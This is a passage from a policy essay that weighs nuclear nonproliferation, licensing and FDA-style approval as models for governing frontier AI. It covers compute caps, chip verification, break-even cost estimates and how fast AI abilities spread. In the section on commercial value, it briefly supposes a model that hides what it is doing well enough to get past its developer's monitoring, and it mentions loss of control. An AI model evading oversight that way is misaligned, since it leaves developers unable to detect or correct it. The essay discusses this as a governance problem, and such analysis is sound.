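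These limits are low. MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A company could not get permission for another such model by submitting a safety case, however good, so the proposal is a declared moratorium above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it after researchers had spent years solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence. No single developer could meet these conditions on behalf of the whole field.

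MIRI models the opening article of its draft agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons while restraining everyone else, whereas MIRI's draft would require the two leading AI powers to stop first. Baruch's plan also required sacrifices from the leading power, but a dispute over the veto helped defeat it. MIRI's draft avoids that dispute by having the United States and China govern the agreement together by unanimous consent.

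The weakness of this arrangement is that either country could block a ruling against itself. MIRI would therefore let members act on their own against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, in extreme cases, with cyberattacks or military strikes. The council would review the use of force afterwards. A strike by one nuclear power on another's data centre could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent, although MIRI thinks frightened governments might attack anyway without a treaty.

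Similar drafts have existed for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and cited Guterres's support for an AI counterpart to the IAEA as evidence of interest in international rules. Governments have not adopted anything like it, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate, and inspectors took decades more to gain their current powers.

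### Checking chips and training runs

An AI treaty needs something that inspectors can count. In 2023 the researcher Mauricio Baker compared verifying such a treaty with verifying nuclear arms control and was cautiously optimistic. By Hatz's summary, he argued that AI verification could become about as hard as the nuclear verification that inspectors have already managed, provided that they concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods and institutions in advance. Software is easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

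Inspectors would first have to find the chips, then find out what the chips were doing. One method, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, would have each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. They would not have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips at a site were doing forbidden work, and inspectors examined n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one offender would be:

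1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips were being used to cheat, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching one. But this calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about. The IAEA had the same difficulty with Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors were checking its declared sites. The agency then developed an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to Robichaud, 140 states have accepted it.

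Scher and colleagues would give intelligence agencies much of the work of finding AI chips. Governments would trace chips from the factory, look for unexplained electricity use, protect whistleblowers and demand inspections at short notice. Tracing new chips would not be enough, because many chips are already in use and smugglers have moved some past export controls. At monitored sites, inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data, since large training runs need fast connections between chips.

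More recent work is more detailed but doesn't remove the main difficulty. In 2025 Baker and a larger group described six partly independent ways of checking large AI projects, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and reports from staff. Much of the equipment had yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, because an owner could defeat remote checks, for instance by not updating a chip's software. O'Keefe concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring can work at a cost that countries would accept.

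MIRI's limit of 16 chips is the closest equivalent in these proposals to a significant quantity. An H100 might do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations. They could pass 10^22, where monitoring begins, in about eighteen days. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but it would need years to train a prohibited model. Somebody could train one much faster by linking many small clusters, which is why the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

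The main difference from plutonium is that the dangerous amount of computing power shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same ability would need 1/27 as much after three years, and the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 0.6 of a chip. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

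So they would restrict the research too. They cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear data as a precedent, and would check compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the work. This is the least attractive part of the plan, as they more or less admit, but it is hard to see how a fixed limit on chips could last without it.

Counting chips also doesn't track the models already trained on them. Stealing a bomb removes its plutonium from the stockpile, but copying a model leaves every chip in place. If that model could do serious harm or automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control who ran it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop development before such systems exist. The leading laboratories already use AI for a growing share of their research.

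### Who may hold it, and whether it is safe

Nonproliferation suits dangers that grow with the number of people who have a technology. Every additional country with nuclear weapons is another government that might use them and another place where someone might steal them. The same reasoning applies to AI models that could help make a pathogen. Even here, the comparison needs an adjustment because AI companies, unlike nuclear states, sell the public access to their best models. Keeping chips from terrorists would not help much if they could subscribe to a model without good safeguards, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want the safeguards tested.

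Loss of control is a different problem, since it can begin with a developer that everyone agreed should have the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the five recognised nuclear states to show that their weapons were safe, and its compulsory safeguards do not apply to them. It allowed the United States to keep its bombs regardless of how close the country had come to an accidental explosion at Goldsboro. A similar AI agreement would restrict the countries furthest behind and leave the leading developers alone, although those developers would probably be the first to build a system that nobody could control.

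Robichaud also points out that the IAEA knows which civilian activities could lead to a bomb and can monitor them. With AI, separating military from peaceful uses would not remove the risk, because a civilian system could also escape control.

Supporters can reply that nonproliferation allows time to learn how to prove AI safe, and stops other countries from undercutting those that wait. I find this persuasive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A strict premarket safety requirement in one country could therefore delay a dangerous system only briefly, and might let a less careful developer build it first. O'Keefe's proposal addresses this by denying companies outside the group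 the chips they would need to overtake those that follow its rules.

On this argument, nonproliferation supports a premarket requirement but does not replace it. The time it gains is useful only if the permitted developers spend it on safety, and the nuclear record is discouraging. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised in 1968 to negotiate an end to the arms race "at an early date", and France and China made the same promise when they joined in 1992. According to Robichaud, the Americans and Soviets still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. They had kept most other countries from acquiring such weapons and had felt little pressure to give up their own.

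An AI agreement would need a separate rule for its members, such as O'Keefe's safety standards or MIRI's conditions for restarting development. O'Keefe expects the standards to work best when private companies build the systems and governments regulate them in good faith. He warns that governments may be tempted to regulate their national champions leniently for security reasons.

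## Commercial value, and the case for dropping the nuclear comparison

Supporters of licensing, state control and nonproliferation all draw on nuclear history. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, think AI policy should not rest on it at all. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that the comparison makes governments overestimate how much they can control the spread of AI, and that it draws attention to weapons when most of what AI offers is economic.

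### Three differences from the bomb

Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses in almost every industry. Nuclear technology has one dominant strategic use, the bomb, and one large civilian use, power generation, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Even armed forces will mostly use AI for work such as analysis and planning, and those uses don't make it a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn add that if a model might help someone build a weapon, so might a doctorate in physics, which governments don't regulate as they do weapons.

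The comparison with a doctorate is weaker than the rest of the argument. A doctorate takes years to earn, and a university knows who its students are, whereas a model can help thousands of strangers on the day of its release. Governments also control some advanced study. Britain, for instance, requires many foreign postgraduates to obtain a security certificate before studying sensitive subjects.

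Horowitz and Kahn also think AI lacks an excludable input to match fissile material, which matters mainly for nonproliferation.

The last difference Horowitz and Kahn identify is strategic value. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and having even one old, crude weapon changes how other countries treat it. That is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Getting a first machine gun, aircraft carrier or AI model changes a country's position less sharply, because the value of these technologies depends on how well they perform. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

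This is a good reason not to expect a single moment when AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, but a weaker reason to relax about safety, because a model's danger can jump even when its usefulness rises gradually. A model only slightly better than its predecessor at hiding what it is doing might be the first to get past its developer's monitoring.

### Patel and the industrial revolution

Patel supports the argument about generality with a comparison to industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy and also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular dangerous products, rather than letting the government requisition any factory it wanted. Patel would have them do the same with AI by forbidding specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, that would be just as unacceptable from a person.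 Other laws would restrict what governments may do with AI, especially surveillance.

Prohibiting harmful acts would deal well with much misuse. A law against cyberattacks applies whatever tool the attacker used, places no burden on honest customers, and is familiar work for courts. But such laws work mainly by threatening punishment, which deters only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Convicting somebody after an engineered pandemic would help very little. If a system escapes its operators' control, nobody may have chosen to commit the forbidden act.

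Industrial history also offers more support for premarket rules than Patel suggests. Steam power was the general-purpose technology of its day. After boiler explosions killed many people on American steamboats, Congress passed a law in 1852 that required inspectors to test the boilers of passenger boats under pressure and to license the engineers who ran them. The government neither took over the steam industry nor relied on prosecuting people after explosions. However, the inspectors had a test that worked, because a boiler that withstood well above its normal pressure was unlikely to burst in ordinary use. Nobody has an equivalent test for a frontier model.

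### Approval as for drugs

After rejecting the nuclear model, Horowitz and Kahn list some better ones, starting with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA approval of new drugs is a familiar example of a premarket safety requirement, so someone can reject the nuclear analogy completely and still support such a requirement for AI. Horowitz and Kahn may want something narrower, since they emphasise standards and existing institutions that each oversee one sector. This could mean approving a program that reads X-rays without licensing the general model it is built on.

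Security researchers Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis are more explicit. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), published by the London think tank Chatham House, they recommend an FDA-like approach to releasing AI products. Companies would launch products in stages, with audits and an assessment of direct and indirect effects. Afina and Lewis recommended this even though they saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI threatened human survival.

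Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea more closely with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company must run tests before it takes the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The veto gives the regulator influence over how companies test and leads them to test more than they otherwise would. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it has reason to keep the trust of the officials who will judge its next product.

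Some of this fits frontier AI well. AI developers also depend on a steady supply of new products. The leading developers are few, large and well known, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out could notice. Clinical trials are similarly hard to hide from a drug regulator.

Drug approval fits AI less well when regulators have to define the product. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval. Customers can change a model by training it further or connecting it to other software, so a regulator might approve one system while the public uses a more dangerous one. A drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal and run an unapproved model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to start before training.

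Measuring the risk is even harder. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. They have long experience with liver damage, for example, and statistical methods for estimating how often a drug causes it. AI testers have no comparable list of known harms, and tend to check for the disasters they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

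Drug approval also depends on being able to survive mistakes. Suppose a company tests a drug on 3,000 people and none suffers serious harm. It can then be 95% confident that the drug seriously harms fewer than about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the trial will probably miss the harm, but about ten cases will appear among the first 100,000 patients and the regulator can withdraw the drug. An AI catastrophe might happen without smaller harms first to warn the regulator.

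The FDA learned from disasters. Under a 1906 law, the government could remove a bad drug only after it had gone on sale. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell hope AI regulators can learn similarly from lighter rules, such as mandatory incident reporting. But they concede that the worst risks could leave the world in a state it cannot easily escape, and so may call for strict rules from the start.

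Even a regulator as experienced as the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, the manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. American banks faced much closer supervision, with more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022. AI developers had nothing comparable. Carpenter and Ezell think that the conditions for effective approval might not yet exist, but that governments could create them.

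The White House considered the idea in the spring of 2026. In May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said new models should be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that AI companies and other White House officials objected, and the June order made review voluntary. In July the departing adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). An article in Just Security points out that the order still set up a government benchmark for dangerous cyberattack ability, which compulsory approval would need. This is one of the easier dangers to measure, since testers can see whether an attack succeeds.

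### What AI earns, and what peaceful bombs earned

Generality matters to a premarket requirement mainly because it increases the commercial value lost when a regulator refuses approval. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. It cited an estimate of nearly $200 billion for all generative AI. Most of this revenue would come under American rules. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

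*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic alone had reached a revenue rate of about $81 billion a year by the end of October. Anthropic calculates this rate by multiplying its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, so one good month can inflate the figure. Its ordinary accounts show $17.0 billion of revenue for the September quarter. That is more than the total for the first half of 2026, as given in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Over that year, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900.

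Revenue is only a rough guide to value. Customers usually gain more than they pay, although some may be spending on experiments that produce nothing useful. Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud platforms differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it is.

The world's reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At an assumed price of $75 per megawatt-hour, that is worth about $200 billion, roughly the size of the generative AI market. Governments license every reactor despite the value of the electricity. But the AI market is growing, while nuclear output has barely changed in twenty years.

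Nuclear bombs have no commercial market, although the United States looked for one. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission announced the Plowshare Program to use nuclear explosions for civilian engineering. Edward Teller, then director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed blasting out harbours and a canal in Alaska and using explosions to extract oil from shale. *Plowshare Program*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Energy, lists 27 tests with a total of 35 explosions between 1961 and 1973.

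Natural gas extraction was the most promising use. In December 1967 the Commission and the El Paso Natural Gas Company set off a 29-kiloton device under New Mexico to crack rock that held its gas too tightly. Production rose to six to eight times its earlier rate, according to the Livermore laboratory's page *The Plowshare Program*, but the quality of the gas was a problem. Western states worried about contamination with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. By 1974 the government and its partners had spent about $82 million on gas tests. The Department of Energy's history reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40% of that sum. Drillers were also developing ways to crack rock with pressurised fluid, and the programme ended in 1975.

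Planners had generally been confident that they could carry out the projects safely, at least by the standards of the time. They were less confident of beating the price of conventional methods, and they never won enough support from Congress or the public. The hope of a civilian market did not loosen state control either, because a device for digging canals was so similar to a weapon that the Commission kept the designs secret.

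### A break-even calculation

A premarket requirement costs something whenever it delays a useful system. Leaving aside the cost of the paperwork, it pays for itself if:

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > yearly value forgone × years of delay

As an illustration, suppose the requirement holds back AI worth $500 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or roughly eight years of the world's economic output. The $500 billion figure is two and a half times the August estimate of the generative AI market. The calculation does not discount future dollars.

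A two-year delay then costs $1 trillion. The requirement breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. If developers need twenty years to produce the evidence, the cost is $10 trillion and the break-even fall is 1 percentage point. The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss:

| Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even fall, two-year delay | Break-even fall, twenty-year delay |
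|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 10 points | 100 points |
| $100 trillion | 1 point | 10 points |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| $100,000 trillion | 0.001 points | 0.01 points |

A loss of $10 trillion is somewhat less than the International Monetary Fund's estimate of what Covid-19 cost the world economy. A twenty-year delay could break even against a disaster of that size only if the disaster were otherwise certain. The largest loss is eight billion deaths valued at $12.5 million each, close to the value that American agencies place on preventing one death. For a loss that large, a two-year delay breaks even if the probability of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the same as the illustrative limit for loss of control in *Affirmative safety*.

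The comparison with nuclear war therefore gives the argument some support. Crib testing can be justified without it, but a rule that might hold back every frontier model for decades makes sense only if the possible loss is enormous.

Delaying private nuclear bombs forgoes almost no commercial value each year. Even if the Plowshare gas had earned the top estimate, about $33 million over 25 years, a two-year delay would have cost less than $3 million. That delay would break even if it reduced the probability of a $1,000 trillion loss by about 3 in a billion. A government can therefore ban private bombs without weighing any evidence about their safety. Nuclear weapons are valuable for deterrence, but a ban on private ownership leaves that value with the state.

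The $500 billion figure could be far too high or too low for AI. Models already on sale would presumably remain available, so a delay would deprive the public only of what new models would add. According to You and Bye, revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because people are still adopting them. If new models accounted for a fifth of the value, the break-even fall for a two-year delay would be 0.02 points. If AI were adding $5 trillion a year, it would be 1 point.

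Critics of a de facto moratorium worry that proof of safety will never come. If the potential loss is $1,000 trillion, a 200-year delay would have to lower its probability by 10 percentage points to be justified. After 2,000 years, the forgone value would equal the loss, and no reduction in risk could justify waiting longer.

That result is slightly unfair to the requirement, because it adds up AI's benefits for ever but counts only about eight years of lost output from a catastrophe. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy the output of every later year too. Let W be the world's yearly output without the blocked AI, A the amount that AI would add, and p the chance that going ahead ends everything. If a permanent ban removed the risk completely, it would come out ahead when:

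p > A / (W + A)

With W at $120 trillion and A at $0.5 trillion, the threshold is about 0.4%. If AI would double world output, the threshold rises to 50%. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore have a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban, even if they take the danger seriously. A temporary requirement is much easier to defend, so the time needed to produce acceptable evidence is one of the most important numbers in the dispute.

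### When the danger pays

Some critics of the AI companies see the revenue as a reason to adapt the nuclear analogy rather than drop it. In their version, each bomb larger than the last pays its builder in gold, but above some unknown size the next one would ignite the atmosphere. Builders would keep making larger bombs and getting richer, without learning from their successes how close they were to the limit. Profit did not drive the work on the first real bombs, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar for its part.

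AI revenue roughly follows the loop You and Bye describe, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate. But Anthropic is raising money to build more of the technology it describes.

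A company's calculation also differs from the public's. The price range in Anthropic's November filing implied a value of around $1 trillion. Suppose a company of that size expects a release to add $10 billion to its value. If a catastrophe would cost shareholders only their shares, the release looks worthwhile to them at any risk below 1%. Suppose the public would gain ten times as much, $100 billion, but would lose $1,000 trillion in a catastrophe. For the public, the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 0.01%, a limit a hundred times stricter. Executives and shareholders would die in the catastrophe too, which narrows the gap, but competition widens it. Patel grants that a safeguard that slows one developer achieves little unless its rivals adopt it.

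A fair objection to the repaired analogy is that much of the gold goes to the public, as better medicine or cheaper services. These benefits are a real reason to release an AI system, and a private bomb doesn't offer them. If two inventions each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the one that might also cure cancer would hardly be the worse of the two.

The objection and the analogy are compatible. Because AI has benefits, somebody should weigh them before blocking a model, but it should not be the developer, who stands to profit. The FDA already works this way, and approves quite toxic cancer drugs when they help patients enough. Reactor law is less flexible. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" requires. Drug approval is therefore the better precedent for a technology as valuable as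 AI, even though drug regulators have much better evidence to work with.

### What would change the estimates

Higher revenue raises both the cost of delay and the temptation to release, so it will not settle this disagreement. A better measure would be how much customers lose when they have only last year's models. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 was a small natural experiment. If customers carried on almost as before with older models, the cost of waiting is lower than the company's total sales suggest. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and a delay of years could cost far more per month.

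Regulators could learn how long it takes to prove a system safe by publishing a standard and inviting developers to try to meet it before it became compulsory. If one succeeded within a few months, the complaint that the requirement is a de facto moratorium would be much weaker. If several good teams failed for years, supporters would have to openly defend a long delay or accept weaker evidence.

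How much a review lowers the risk is hardest to measure, because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevented. A regulator could instead give its own reviewers the planted-deception test from *Affirmative safety* and record how many of the faulty models they caught. If the reviewers missed most of the faulty models, approval would offer little protection, however long the review took.

How well Patel's alternative works depends on what causes serious AI incidents. If nearly all of them begin with a person breaking a law, bans on specific uses look adequate for much of the problem. However, such bans do not cover an agent that does serious damage on its own while its operator is using it lawfully.

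## How fast each technology spreads

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, eighty-one years after the first nuclear test. But AI abilities that only the leading companies can offer at first tend to appear within a year in models anyone can download. A premarket safety requirement restrains only the developers a regulator can reach, so its value depends partly on how soon other developers can produce the same abilities.

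### What the first bombs cost

Between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Japan, the American bomb programme spent $1.83 billion, which Ord converts to about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. At its peak in June 1944, it employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand. Only 8% of the money went to scientific work. About 80% went to two sites that produced fissile material: enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford.

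The research was hard despite its small budget. Good physicists were scarce, and no government could have trained many more before the war ended. But the split in spending between research and plants helps explain why the plants protected the American lead better than secrecy did.

Efforts to keep nuclear research secret failed early, and gaps in what was published sometimes gave information away. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, persuaded Fermi in 1939 not to publish on it, but a team in Paris published anyway. Within weeks, German officials held a secret meeting about fission. In 1940, Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals. In August 1945, three days before the war ended, the US government issued an official account of the project. The second edition left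 out a sentence about a fault that can shut down reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned that the fault was important.

Spies did more damage, and historians often estimate that they saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord puts the leaks of key ideas at between two months and two years after each breakthrough. By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but it did not test one until August 1949 because it was short of uranium and still had to build the reactors and plants that turn uranium into plutonium. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

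### Why there are only nine nuclear states

Forecasters both underestimated and overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a weapon by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came only a few months after that estimate. In early 1963, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many others could follow as the cost fell, perhaps by a factor of two to five.

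Four countries had the bomb when McNamara wrote, so the forecast implied twelve. By 1973 only China and Israel had joined them, making six. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six weapons that it later dismantled. The other four countries on the list, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons although they were not on the list.

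Four rich countries that McNamara expected to build a bomb never did, though all of them had the industry to do it. They are good evidence for Robichaud's view that most states chose not to build one. About two dozen countries still keep some of the necessary capability in case they later want a bomb.

Prevention explains other cases better. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country got a weapon. But force, sanctions and export controls have a mediocre record against governments that persist, as Pakistan and North Korea showed. The two explanations also overlap. West Germany chose not to build a bomb, but it was in an alliance that offered American protection to members without nuclear weapons.

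Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If that is mainly because other governments chose not to build them, the nuclear record is less encouraging for AI than it looks, because few governments would choose to go without a technology this valuable.

### The first AI system and the copies

Building a leading AI system takes money on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about what the entire Manhattan Project would cost in today's money, although much of that spending goes to serving customers.

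Nuclear weapons and AI models differ most in what it takes to make a second copy. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, and Ord calculates that each wartime uranium bomb took about $97 million in running costs, not counting what the government had already paid for the plants. Copying a model means copying a file. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the file would take about six hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running the model is harder because it would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would have cost about $1.1 million in 2025. But users can shrink the file or rent the chips by the hour.

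The time an AI capability takes to reach rival developers needs to be estimated separately from the time it takes to reach everyone else. Rivals have to train their own systems, while everyone else can wait for a developer to publish one. The second delay is usually measured as the lag between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models of equal ability.

Open models lag only months behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is more trustworthy because a model's training data may have included the public questions.

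Estimates of the lag for cyberattacks are a little longer than Epoch AI's overall average. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One test was a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor.

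A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI measured some of its biggest jumps in cyber capability with two closed models from April 2026, and warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match them on the same schedule. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. These figures also measure the lag from a closed model's release, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps a model in-house for several months.

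Companies in several countries now publish large models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*).

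AI capabilities also get cheaper after they first appear. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. McNamara's study forecast that the cost of a nuclear programme would fall at most fivefold. The rate for AI varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

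These figures describe the cost of using a model, which matters most for misuse. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, an attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

### Chips as a partial substitute for uranium

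Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Few companies can make advanced chips, and customs officers can count them as they cross borders. Customs records can reveal smuggling, much as plutonium accounts can reveal missing plutonium. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as a sign of about $3 billion in smuggled chips.

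The number of AI chips smuggled into China is enormous by nuclear standards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power.

Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, long denied that they were being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, first admitted it publicly at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules but that its supply chain was too complicated to track, and that the leak came from "our customers' customers' customer", as AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Nvidia had tried to check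 its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to open all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia could only refuse further orders, because it lacked the kind of legal right to inspect that the IAEA has over declared plutonium.

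Chinese developers could also get round the controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad. Counting chips would not reveal this, because every chip stays where the seller delivered it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that in November the Commerce Department closed that loophole and began requiring licences for five more countries with a high risk of diversion.

The United States also allows some sales of the AI chips it tries to keep from China. A January 2026 rule lets Nvidia apply, case by case, to export its H200 chips there. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow sales of up to a million chips. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that in early December, congressional leaders agreed to add a ban on Blackwell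 sales to China to the annual defence bill, for at least 18 months.

The controls hold China back despite these gaps. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Rhodium Group calculates that strictly enforcing the controls and ending H200 sales would raise America's lead over China in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be between fivefold and seventeenfold, depending mainly on how many chips China learns to make.

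The value of a lead in chips is less clear. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took eleven times as much computing to train. About 2,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the median estimate for smuggled chips, could do the computing for Kimi K2.5 in twelve weeks, although experiments and failed runs would take more.

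Uranium enrichment also became more efficient. After the war, small teams developed centrifuges that were about 50 times more efficient than the wartime methods, according to Ord. Enrichment plants became cheaper and easier to hide, but a bomb still needed kilograms of uranium, which inspectors could weigh. By contrast, the number of chips that inspectors would have to look for keeps shrinking.

Horowitz and Kahn, who deny that AI has an excludable input, argue in AI Frontiers that today's few chip suppliers will not always dominate and that export controls give rivals more reason to develop substitutes. On their view, controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. This is probably right about the long run, but controls on fissile material also mostly delayed proliferation, sometimes by decades. The more serious weakness of chip controls is that they cover only training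 and heavy use, so a country that could never have trained Kimi K3 can still download it.

### Checking first when nobody can recall a model

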